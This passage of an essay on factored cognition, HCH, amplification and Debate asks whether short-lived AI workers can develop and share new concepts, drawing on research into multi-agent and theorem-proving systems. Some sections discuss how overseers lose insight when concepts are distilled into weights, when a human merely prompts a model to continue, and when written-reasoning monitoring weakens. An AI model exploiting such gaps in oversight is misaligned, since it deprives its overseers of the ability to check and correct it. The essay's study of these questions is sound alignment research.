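Models can also confuse a pointer with what it points to. Zhang and colleagues collected examples from Qwen3-Coder to train a smaller model, and found that Qwen3-Coder often mixed up the command for returning an answer with the command for returning a stored variable. They corrected these mistakes automatically and trained the smaller model on about 1,000 examples, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. So it seems that models can learn to use pointers fairly easily.

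In another test, on a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 26.0% of the mathematics questions. As a recursive system it solved only 5.6%, but it solved 32.0% when the researchers added written hints about how to split up the problems. People wrote those hints, and none of these benchmarks asks for a new concept. Still, the results show that giving the model the right text can greatly improve a system that otherwise splits problems badly.

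### Stored files instead of relayed summaries

Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents, each with its own context window. At first, everything the subagents found had to pass through the lead agent. Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save long outputs as files and return only a short reference. The files preserve the original wording, and the lead agent no longer has to copy it.

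The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the files contributed. Much of the improvement may come simply from using more tokens. Systems of this kind use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and in Anthropic's analysis of a separate browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

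The system also had the duplication problem that Vaniver predicted. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. More communication didn't always help, since early versions of the agents distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic mostly relied on more detailed instructions about who should do what. That works when the lead agent can foresee the overlap, but two branches can discover the same concept without anyone assigning them to.

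In the version Anthropic described, subagents running at the same time couldn't coordinate, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them before they finished. A definition from one subagent could therefore help only the next batch. Letting subagents exchange results while they work would remove the delay, but Anthropic expected it to be hard to keep the shared information consistent and stop errors from spreading. It also considered such systems a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. Developing a new theory would often be such a task.

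Anthropic found one effective way to pass on what an agent had learned. It gave an agent a tool with a faulty description, and the agent rewrote the description after trying the tool dozens of times. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. They didn't have to search for the lesson, because it was attached to the tool they were about to use. A tree could attach the definition of uniform convergence to the false conjecture about continuous limits, where anyone who tried to prove the conjecture again would find it. The worker on areas would still miss it until somebody attached it to her problem as well.

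## Whether a short-lived worker can use a concept it did not build

Suppose somebody has now attached the 240-word message defining uniform convergence to the problem about areas. The worker there has an hour, and she knows limits but has never heard of uniform convergence. How much the message helps her depends on the question. If she is asked to apply the definition, she only has to follow instructions. If the question doesn't mention convergence, she has to notice for herself that the definition matters. And some questions require the fluency of an experienced analyst, who can adapt a concept to cases its author never considered.

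### Three questions for one worker

An easy question would be whether the functions $x/(1+nx)$ converge uniformly to 0 between 0 and 1. (The three questions here are illustrations.) The message tells her to check how large the gap gets. At $x = 0$ there is no gap, and for any larger $x$,

$$\frac{x}{1+nx} < \frac{x}{nx} = \frac{1}{n} .$$

The gap never exceeds $1/n$, which tends to 0, so the answer is yes. Anyone who can handle an inequality could do this.

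Now suppose she is asked whether some function equals 1 at 0 and has a slope equal to its own value everywhere. She rewrites this as $y(x) = 1 + \int_0^x y(t)\,dt$ and tries successive approximation. She starts with $y_0 = 1$, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get $y_1 = 1+x$, substitutes that to get $y_2 = 1+x+x^2/2$, and so on. At every $x$ between 0 and 1, the results approach some number $y(x)$. She takes the limit of both sides and reports that $y$ solves the equation.

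She is right, but her proof has a gap. She assumed that the areas under the approximations tend to the area under their limit, which is false for functions like $n^2x(1-x)^n$. Uniform convergence fills the gap, and it holds here because after $n$ rounds the error is below $3/(n+1)!$ at every $x$ between 0 and 1. The message includes the fact that areas converge when functions converge uniformly. But the question never mentioned convergence, and the line that needs it looks like routine algebra, so she may not think of the message.

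For fluency, take the areas under $x^n$ between 0 and 1. The convergence isn't uniform, so the message's fact about areas doesn't apply, and a worker who only follows the message has to stop. (She could calculate these particular areas, but the method below also works when nobody can.) An analyst would cut off a thin strip of width $\delta$ next to 1. To the left of the strip the functions are at most $(1-\delta)^n$, so they converge uniformly there. Inside the strip they are at most 1, so the area is at most $\delta$. The whole area is therefore at most

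$$(1-\delta)^n + \delta ,$$

and since she can make $\delta$ as small as she likes, the areas tend to 0.

Each line of this is easy to check, but thinking of the strip was hard. Whoever thinks of it can add a sentence to the message: "If uniform convergence fails only near one point, try cutting out a small piece around it." The next worker can follow that like any other rule. So workers can add an expert's techniques to messages one at a time, but somebody still has to think of each one first.

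### Cognitive primitives

The analyst has something the worker lacks, which Harth calls a cognitive primitive. This is an operation that a person performs in one step without seeing how. Most people know immediately that 5 × 8 is 40. A programmer knows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ in the same way, while other people have to start at 2 and keep doubling. A strong chess player sees at once how promising a position is.

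He developed this in reply to an argument against factored cognition that Rohin Shah had described on a podcast. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could answer very hard problems immediately. When people asked how, he said, in Shah's telling, that he had asked himself what sort of answer it should be, decided on a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Shah's point was that this process doesn't sound very decomposable.

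Harth doesn't think Ramanujan had a special mode of thought. In his view, people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, and almost all thinking is unconscious, even for 5 × 8. Ramanujan just had a primitive that accomplished far more than most. A tree could easily copy his two questions, but it would still need a worker who can answer them.

A tree can therefore either help its workers form new primitives or get by with those they bring. Like other skills that Harth considers hard to pass on, forming new primitives usually takes talent and long experience. He doubts that the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastery is literally true, but says that anything in that range is out of reach. A tree with 10,000 one-hour workers has 10,000 hours in total, but each worker has only one hour. Harth accepts that workers probably form some primitives during a run, since all learning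 involves this. He also suggests starting with an expert, though he thinks the tree couldn't add much to her stock of primitives.

His argument seems strongest for fluency. Elsewhere, Harth suggests that people learn mostly by hiding complexity, grouping the parts of a subject into units they no longer have to examine. A worker who has just read the definition of uniform convergence has to keep track of $\varepsilon$, $N$, $n$ and $x$, and which depends on which, while an analyst thinks "close everywhere at once" and can concentrate on the problem.

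The doubling example, though, suggests that a worker can apply a definition without having the primitive for it. Someone without the primitive for $2^{10}$ can still get 1,024 by taking more steps, and a tree can supply an enormous number of steps. The tree can't so easily replace a primitive for which nobody knows the steps, like the one that suggested a continued fraction or a strip next to 1. In those cases, it has to search for the idea or find a worker who already has the primitive.

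### Nobody left in the room

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, raised a related objection in a comment to Harth. He pictures a person's understanding as a huge number of small processes running in parallel, each doing little except checking for situations where it is relevant. For example, programmers can use the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, even though it has exceptions, because other processes check for file paths, code that draws windows and buttons, and calls to system libraries.

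Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, she would present her report and leave, so she couldn't add anything important later. This made him "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach, though he agreed that it might work.

The worker with the differential equation is in this position. An analyst would probably feel uneasy about moving the limit inside the integral. The worker who invented uniform convergence would have felt uneasy too, but she is no longer there. Strong HCH allows people to call her back, but that doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because someone would first have to suspect that the step was wrong.

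Harth had reached a similar conclusion by watching himself think. When he works on a hard problem, it feels like waiting for the right explanation to appear. Even so, he told Byrnes not to dismiss factored cognition, because a problem with it may have a solution.

### Hiring the watchers

One possible solution is to have other workers check whether stored concepts apply. As a worker writes each step of a proof, the tree sends it to a fresh worker along with one stored concept, and the fresh worker decides whether the concept matters there. Short-lived workers are better at applying a concept they are given than at noticing that they need one. For example, "Does this step need uniform convergence?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything wrong with this proof?"

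Suppose the proof has 20 steps and the tree has stored 1,000 concepts. Checking each concept against each step takes 20,000 checks. At two minutes per check, one to read about the concept and one to look at the step, that is about 670 hours to check one hour of work. Ideal HCH can use any number of workers, but a real system probably couldn't do this for every proof.

The tree could save most of that by using 34 watchers and giving each one the whole proof and 30 concepts. She would read for half an hour and check the steps for another half hour. But she would have to notice which of 30 unfamiliar definitions fits a given step, after knowing them for less than an hour, and the watchers were there to replace that ability.

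Even if the watchers' time doesn't count, the worker who wrote the proof has to read their warnings. If one in a hundred of 20,000 checks raises a false alarm, reading those 200 warnings at a minute each takes her more than three hours. A second round of watchers could check the warnings first. If they are also wrong one time in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first round's, only about two false alarms reach her. But copies of one person may well make the same mistakes. Each round also misses some real problems. If each catches 90% of the problems that reach it, she learns of 81% of them.

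A large stock of concepts creates its own problems. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) describes them for automatic provers, which first select library results that look useful for a new conjecture. If people have left important lemmas out of the library, the prover has to rediscover them repeatedly. If the library holds many similar variants of one theorem, those variants may fill the selection and exclude a different theorem that the proof also needs. A tree that stored every version of uniform convergence might crowd out other concepts in the same way.

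The watchers can also see only what somebody writes down. That is enough for the differential equation, where the doubtful step is written down. But Byrnes's processes also work on thoughts, and if a worker considers the right idea for two seconds and drops it without writing it down, no watcher can object.

### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises an objection about learning in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines workers who each live for one day, start with arithmetic, and are smart enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of them could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

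Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the network's weights change. The full table of these changes, the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so the method avoids writing it out. Yudkowsky chose this method because it has no simple metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without a real understanding of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design, let alone invent it.

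The objection resembles cousin_it's remark about calculus, although Yudkowsky's larger worry was safety. He granted that the workers might succeed by following, step by step, a program they didn't understand, each like "an immortal dog" trained to operate a computer. But then their good intentions wouldn't influence what the program did.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. Inventing algorithms like Hessian-free optimization was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he didn't propose testing that, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him. In the comments, he thought there was a good chance of convincing demonstrations within a year or two, in which people would split up tasks of this kind. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said he thought not, and that progress had been reasonable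 but much slower than he had hoped.

He also argued on theoretical grounds that people can distribute anything they can formalise, because workers can pass the formal statements around. Intuition, on this view, only reaches quickly what the formal rules would reach slowly, and a tree is good at slow work. The central calculation in Hessian-free optimization fits this description. Suppose the error is $w^2$, where $w$ is the only weight. The slope is 6 at $w = 3$ and 6.2 at $w = 3.1$. It changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so the curvature is $0.2/0.1 = 2$. With a million weights, a worker can do the same along any chosen direction without seeing the Hessian. Someone who knows only arithmetic could follow this recipe if she received the slopes. But she wouldn't know when it was worth using or what to try if it failed, and that knowledge seems to be what Yudkowsky meant by using it in a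 design.

Commenters also discussed how long a worker needs to live. One found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could match any human intellectual progress. He doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week, because learning what others had found might take a day or two. That would leave most of the week for new work, but it is far longer than ten minutes. Another commenter worried that even a week might be too short for creative problems, because each scientist could spend all of it catching up and then vanish.

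Christiano responded that no single worker needs to hold the whole idea. If a theory says that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B. With uniform convergence, this works only up to a point. A parent can cut the interval into a thousand pieces and give each to a different worker, who finds an $N$ that works throughout her piece. The largest of the thousand works everywhere. But if the parent keeps cutting until every worker has a single point, each will still report an $N$, and there may be no largest one, as with $x^n$ between 0 and 1. The workers have then established only ordinary convergence, and none of them can see what is missing. Whoever chooses the pieces has to understand the concept well enough to stop cutting before the pieces become single points.

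### Workers who have already read the textbook

Some of this changes when the workers are language models. A current model was trained on many textbooks that cover uniform convergence, so it would probably question the step in the differential equation without a message from another worker. In Harth's terms, it starts with an expert's primitives in almost every established field. Cousin_it's worry about learning calculus in a day therefore no longer applies.

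When another branch has just invented a definition, the model hasn't seen it in training, and reading it in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model can read a much longer message than a person could in the same time, but like the person, it has to work from the text. Unlike a human worker, though, the model can be retrained. If thousands of workers use the new definition and the next model learns from their answers, the definition may become a primitive for that model. Until then, workers can use the concept only as well as models can use definitions they have just read.

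*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao's Lean version of the book builds much of analysis from scratch, so its definitions often differ from those in Mathlib, which most provers train on. The researchers wrote each exercise in two equivalent forms, one with Tao's definitions in the prompt and one with Mathlib's. Specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and their success rates were about 26 percentage points lower on average with Tao's definitions.

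The drop depended heavily on how many of Tao's special definitions an exercise needed. When it needed none, the provers solved 67% in his form and 68% in Mathlib's. When it needed ten or more, they solved 6% and 53%. General-purpose models, with eight attempts each, lost less on the whole set. GPT-5.1 went from 65% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro from 61% to 46%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 70% to 47%. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the best specialised prover with Tao's definitions, although that prover had done much better than GPT-5.1 in Mathlib's form. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

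Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers struggle to use unfamiliar definitions, and their results support this. In one exercise, the prover had to argue backwards from a number $n$ to all smaller numbers. The best specialised prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's. Tao defines the natural numbers, addition and "less than or equal" afresh, so a prover must first rebuild basic facts about them that Mathlib already provides. But the prompts were close to the *short* message about uniform convergence. They contained what Lean needed to make sense of the exercise and left out other results that might have helped. A prompt with a proper specification might have closed much of the gap.

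The researchers also removed Tao's definitions from the prompts. The best specialised prover then solved 46 exercises instead of 74, and the weakest solved 30 instead of 33. The researchers take this as a sign that provers don't reliably benefit from definitions in the prompt. That seems fair for the weakest prover, but the best one solved 28 more exercises with the definitions, which is a substantial benefit. The models had also already learned most of this mathematics in another form, which could have helped or hindered them. Neither effect would occur with a wholly new concept.

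### Knowing a pattern without being able to use it

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested models on patterns that no model could have seen before (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). They placed unrelated words on a grid, took a random walk across it, and showed a model only the sequence of words. They then gave the model a few examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked it to apply the rule to another word. Because the words were placed at random, the model could succeed only by working out the grid from the walk.

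In models whose internals they could inspect, the researchers found that the representations of the words gradually came to mirror the grid. The models still did badly, with a best accuracy of about 40%, on the smaller grid. When the same words reappeared in the examples of the rule, their representations reflected the grid less faithfully. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it is present in a model but plays no part in its answer. The same problem appeared in a simpler task, where the models could continue a walk directly but struggled to name a next word after only a short interruption.

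GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, both Gemini models tested reached the maximum score. They could learn and apply the rule, and had failed earlier because the prompt had not described the grid.

A grid of words is much simpler than a mathematical concept, so the result is only weak evidence about fluency, but it is relevant to what a branch should send. If a branch sends fifty worked examples and leaves the reader to extract the concept, the reader may learn the pattern but be unable to use it. Stating the definition removes that obstacle, at least when the question makes clear that the definition applies.

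### Libraries with few borrowers

Theorem provers that store lemmas for later come closest to a test of noticing. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) introduced a system in which one group of language-model processes writes proofs while another adds lemmas to a shared library and adapts old ones. For each new problem, the system looks up similar lemmas and puts them in the prompt. *LEGO-Prover* reported that the growing library improved results on miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems.

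Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the published records of successful proofs. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6%, appeared in the prompts that led to a final proof. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two different solutions, and the total rose to six when matching names were enough. The researchers then gave each problem a separate library, so that nothing could pass between problems, and ran both versions on 12 problems. The version without sharing solved only one problem fewer.

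They found the same in TroVE, a system that writes small Python functions for mathematical word problems and saves them for reuse. Across 3,201 test questions, TroVE reused a saved function in three correct solutions. One used a test for perfect squares and two used a test for primes.

A lemma could still help if a proof imitates it without copying it. So *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models and also measured how much of each lemma's text a proof reproduced, allowing for changes and insertions. With GPT-4o-mini, the prompts of 189 successful attempts contained 583 lemmas. Thirteen of the resulting proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. The model could therefore use a lemma it was given. But no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and only one lemma's name appeared in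 two, in a step that an automatic repair later replaced. Looser imitation across problems was no more common for lemmas in the prompt than for stored lemmas that the system hadn't retrieved.

The library's apparent benefit also depended on how the researchers counted effort. They compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that writes each proof directly and has no library. One attempt with LEGO-Prover used about 6 times as much computing as one with the simpler method, or 14 times with o3-mini. The percentages of problems solved were:

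| Model and share of the test problems | No library | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of them | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, a tenth of them | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With an equal number of attempts, the library seemed to help the two stronger models. With equal computing, the advantage vanished.

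This is evidence against the hope that workers will share ideas once they have somewhere to store them, but it is weaker evidence about whether a worker can use a *concept* from elsewhere. Most of the stored lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem, so reuse was impossible there regardless of the model's ability. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also note that the test problems may have offered few chances for reuse. They suspect this especially of TroVE's questions, which are very diverse and have little in common beyond what standard Python libraries already provide. Uniform convergence is useful because many theorems need it, but unrelated competition problems may have no such concept in common.

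A later system, *DreamProver* (2026), tries to fix the library itself by repeatedly abstracting its lemmas, merging those that overlap and discarding others. The paper reports that this improves performance on later theorems. Generalising is a sensible response to lemmas that fit only one problem. But better scores alone wouldn't show that the library was responsible, since LEGO-Prover's scores improved too. We would also need to see the same lemma used in proofs of different theorems, and the system would have to outperform a prover that had no library but used as much computing.

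## Leaving the conceptual step to one amplified node

A designer who doubts that short-lived workers can develop a concept together might give the whole job to one node. Harth's analysis suggests that a single node does part of the job anyway. He observes that every scheme for splitting up thinking contains an unsplit step. In HCH, this is the step where a worker uses the answers to her subquestions to answer her own question.

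In the uniform convergence example, the top worker reached this step when she had a proof, a counterexample and the checker's report that $n$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1. She could ask another worker what condition would prevent this, but he would have to work out the same thing from the same three documents.

Harth therefore suggests judging HCH by this step alone. Suppose a worker has a question of difficulty $d$ and can get perfect answers to any slightly easier question. Let $g(d)$ be the difficulty of what she still has to do herself. If she is multiplying long numbers and has the partial products, she only has to add them, so $g(d)$ grows slowly. If the problem needs a new definition, answers in the old vocabulary may leave most of the difficulty. Harth suspects that finding the right way to split a problem could be most of the work of solving it.

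Ought describes a scheme called meta-execution that tries to split even this step. Normally, a worker looks at her page and decides what to do next. In meta-execution, a second tree receives her page as data behind pointers, works out a good action for her and returns it. But the workers in the second tree have to make decisions too, and Ought acknowledges that a human still makes them in the end. These decisions may be easier, such as which part of the page to open first, but somebody still has to connect the growing $n$ with the order of choices in the proof.

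A designer can strengthen the node that takes the conceptual step in at least four ways: by giving it more time, letting it question the same agent repeatedly, training a model to take the step internally, or having a debater supply the definition for a judge to check.

### More time for a few workers

Giving selected workers extra time adds little labour. In the ten-level tree from the relativity estimate, everyone works for one day. If the 111,111 workers on the top six levels each got 100 days instead, this would add about 11 million days to a total of 1.1 billion, or 1%, because most of the labour is at the bottom.

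Ought considers a mild version of this, in which the clock stops while a worker waits for answers. It objects that this effectively gives her more time to think, which breaks one of the project's main constraints. Passing the notes through a series of fresh workers increases the total time spent on the question without giving any one worker more time, so every idea still has to pass through the notes.

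A worker with 100 days can keep her ideas in her head. To find uniform convergence, she would have to remember the three-term inequality, where $x^n$ makes it fail, which repairs she has rejected and why, and perhaps a vague suspicion about the order in which the proof chooses $n$ and $x$. The rest of the tree would still find proofs and counterexamples for her and test her candidate definitions on other theorems. An overseer could read all her questions to the tree and its answers. But if she sent nothing for three weeks and then sent a definition, he would know little about how she found it. He could ask her to keep a diary, but she would still have to decide which half-formed thoughts to write down.

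Language models make long-lived nodes more realistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Sixteen hours is equal to 64 of Ought's fifteen-minute sessions.

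The comparison is more meaningful because METR excludes long tasks that people could trivially divide. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what she has already tried. Deriving uniform convergence has the same structure, so a single model might get through it without messaging another node.

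However, most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. A worker looking for a new definition has no such success criterion, because a definition that makes the old theorem true may still be the wrong repair.

### One agent or several

If one model can hold a whole derivation, dividing the work may do more harm than good. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team of agents makes from $C$. Then

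$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another. A single agent that sees $C$ could write the same messages for itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The best it can achieve is therefore at least as good as the best that a recipient of $M$ can achieve.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the work of getting an answer out of the information. Suppose a worker has a 600-digit number and has to find the two primes that multiply to it. The number already determines the primes, so a message containing them adds no information about the answer, but it saves her a calculation she could not finish. Messages in HCH are useful for the same reason, since they give a worker the results of thinking she had no time to do. The argument therefore applies best to a team that divides a fixed amount of thinking, and has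 little bearing on a tree that adds more.

Tran and Kiela tested the first situation. They gave models questions that require linking several facts, and limited the total number of thinking tokens. A single agent got the whole budget. In the closest team version, a planner divided the question into steps, and a sequence of workers shared the budget and passed messages forward. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across the models and datasets, compared with 37.6% for the sequence and 38.0% for a pair of debaters. With 100 tokens, it averaged 29.0%, below the teams' 36.4% and 37.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because such small budgets produce essentially no useful reasoning. They conclude that a single agent is the best default at equal budgets.

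The gap at 500 tokens is small, so I read these figures mainly as evidence against a large benefit from dividing the work. A further prediction is that teams can catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context, which could easily happen to a node that has spent weeks on one theorem.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can easily divide, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps its whole history available, while a team has to compress it into messages.

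They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model accounts for little more than a third of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which design would work best, and was right for 87% of the held-out configurations.

Deriving uniform convergence resembles the planning tasks, since the top worker needed each answer before she could ask the next question. Checking the finished definition against a hundred theorems is more like the financial analysis. If the comparison holds for mathematics, which these experiments didn't test, one node should derive the definition and many should check it.

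Software developers have arrived at a similar division of labour. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, imagines two agents that share the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that doesn't fit it. Giving both agents the full instructions prevents some misunderstandings, but each still makes style choices that the other can't see. Yan recommends using one continuous agent by default. When its history gets too long, another model can compress it into the key details and decisions, though he says this is hard to get right. So a single agent that works for long enough also runs into Harth's translation problem, because it has to continue from a summary of its own earlier work.

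Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that some teams of agents had started to work well, as long as one agent did all the writing and the others only advised it. For example, Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code, and it finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer knows nothing about how Devin wrote the code. Yan thinks this is partly because models reason less well with long contexts, and partly because the reviewer has to work backward from the code and so questions things that Devin took for granted. These are a company's figures for its own product. Still, the method would suit a new definition, because the node that invented it could send only the text to a fresh worker and ask her to look for flaws in it.

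Yan's list of open problems still includes how an agent can report a discovery that should change what the agents beside it are doing. A team with only one writing agent avoids much of this problem, because the writer hears about everything. That arrangement would help the worker in a distant branch who is working on areas only if the writer also knew about her.

### Asking the same agent again

The follow-up questions of strong HCH seem like a modest convenience, but Harth worries that they could make the human unnecessary.

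In each round of amplification, the human is supposed to divide her question among several copies of the current model, $A_k$, and combine their answers. But if $A_k$ is already more capable than she is, she may get a better answer by instead giving one copy the whole question and repeatedly telling it to continue.

According to Harth, this removes factored cognition from the scheme altogether, because only the human explicitly divides the question. Without that division, one model just thinks for a long time and a second model learns to reach the same answers faster.

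Harth accepts that this might work, but stresses that the purpose of splitting questions is alignment, and that it isn't the best way to make a system more capable. If a trustworthy human combines answers from a trustworthy model, there is some reason to trust the result, and so to trust a model that successfully imitates it. The same reasoning can then apply to each later round. But a human who only types "continue" contributes no judgement, so her overseers have to trust that $A_k$ remains reliable when it works on a question for much longer than it did in training.

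Cognition's experience suggests that this temptation is real. The company let a small, fast model consult a stronger one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". The small model was often bad at choosing when to ask for help or what to ask about, which limited the whole system's quality. Cognition got better results when the small model shared its entire context and asked broad questions such as "what should I do?", leaving the stronger model to pick out what mattered. A human in a late round of amplification is in the small model's position, and if she does the same, she hands over the decisions that HCH was supposed to leave to her.

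The worry is more serious for models than for people. Ought has to send a follow-up question and the written record to a different person, so the important ideas have to be written down. But a program can save a language model's text and resume from it, so the same model can carry on for hundreds of exchanges.

During those exchanges, the consulted agent has to keep track of everything, including the proof and the failed repairs. The human needs to remember only her goal and the latest reply, and the rest of the tree may have nothing to do. But an overseer can read the replies in order. If the agent reports that $n$ grows near $x = 1$ before it proposes a definition, the overseer can follow that part of the discovery. The human can also interrupt and ask why. This is better than three weeks of silence, though it helps only while she understands the replies.

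Harth's simplest remedy is to tell the human not to use the agent this way. He thinks designers can trade security for capability to varying degrees, and one way to set the degree would be to limit follow-up questions. Allowing none gives weak HCH, while allowing an unlimited number gives a single long-lived thinker. Finding uniform convergence took about five rounds, so a limit of ten might have been enough while still forcing the human to divide larger problems.

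### Training the concept into the next model

Distillation could give a worker the fluency that she can't get from a message. Suppose a human and her assistants conclude that the sum $1 + x/2 + x^2/4 + \dots$ is continuous between 0 and 1. One assistant defines uniform convergence, another bounds the remainder, and the human combines their answers. The next model learns to go directly from the question to the final answer. It doesn't receive the assistants' messages, so it has to find its own way to the answer.

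After thousands of similar questions, it may learn to look immediately for a bound on the remainder that doesn't depend on $x$. In Harth's terms, it would have a new cognitive primitive. A worker in the next round could do in one step what previously took a whole branch, and spend her time on a harder question.

Harth notes that a trained model can approximate an enormous tree only if there are ways to do the tree's calculations with less compute. A good concept is one such way. The model can't repeat a separate derivation for every series, so training rewards it for finding what the derivations have in common. It might even take a conceptual step entirely inside a single node, by forming a concept that no worker had named. For example, workers in two branches could patch their proofs with the same extra condition without noticing the connection, and a model trained on both sets of answers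 might learn to treat the patches alike.

But training also rewards shortcuts that happen to give the right answers. For example, the model might learn to call convergence uniform whenever the limit is continuous, which gives the right answer for $x^n$ but not for $x^n(1-x^n)$. If the training questions include nothing like $x^n(1-x^n)$, the training reward doesn't favor the real concept over the shortcut.

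The main attraction of this approach is that the model needs very little working memory. The rest of the tree produces the answers the model learns from and can check its new answers. An overseer can inspect those answers, but he can't read the concept in the model's weights as he could in the 240-word message. The model may write only "continuous, because the remainder is at most $2/2^n$", which doesn't show whether it would recognise the same condition in a problem about areas. It may also have learned techniques that nobody wrote down, such as cutting out a thin strip near a point where convergence fails.

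Asking the model to write out its reasoning helps, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring through written reasoning works less well for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Distilled concepts are also harder to correct than shared definitions, because a model's weights contain no text to edit or mark as stale. To fix a mistake, the developers would have to find the training answers that caused it, correct them and retrain the model, and they still could not be sure that the mistake was gone.

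### A debater who supplies the definition

In Debate, a more capable agent proposes the definition and a human only judges arguments about it. Harth studies an idealised version with two extremely capable debaters. The first debater answers a question and lists statements that together support the answer. One of these statements must be that the others imply the answer. The second debater picks any statement on the list. The first debater then either supports that statement with a new list or ends the debate, and the judge tries to verify the last statement chosen. The first debater wins if the judge verifies it, and the second wins if the judge is unsure.

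Suppose the question is what condition guarantees that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. (This debate is an illustration.) The first debater answers with uniform convergence, defines it, and supports the answer with four statements:

1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is one $n$ for which $f_n$ is within $\varepsilon/3$ of $f$ at every point.
2. Because that $f_n$ is continuous, it changes by less than $\varepsilon/3$ close enough to $x_0$.
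3. The distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x_0)$ is at most the distance from $f(x)$ to $f_n(x)$, plus the distance from there to $f_n(x_0)$, plus the distance from there to $f(x_0)$.
4. These three statements imply that $f$ is continuous at $x_0$.

If the second debater picks the third statement, the judge only has to see that a detour with two stops can't be shorter than the direct route. She doesn't need to know what convergence is or think of the two stops herself. If the first debater had offered ordinary convergence instead, the first statement would have been false. A false statement can't follow from a list of true ones, so every list supporting it would contain something false for the second debater to pick. Eventually the judge would face a false statement and, unless something fooled her, would be unable to verify it.

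Harth summarises the relationship in a formula that he calls almost fair:

$$\text{Ideal Debate} = \text{HCH} + \text{decomposition oracle}.$$

The oracle is an imaginary device that always correctly tells each worker the best way to split her question. Without it, an HCH tree that proves a theorem produces a similar structure of claims and supporting claims, but a much larger and clumsier one. Harth compares the debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to present a known result, and the HCH worker to a student trying to find the result.

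He gives an exercise that shows how much the oracle can matter. Suppose an answer has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is easy enough for a worker to verify, and she has time to try 100 chosen at random. She has a 1% chance of finding the easy one. The debater goes straight to it, and the judge can verify it as easily as if it were the only one. Shah's defence of brute force implies that a large enough tree could try all 10,000, but the number of candidates may grow much faster than the tree.

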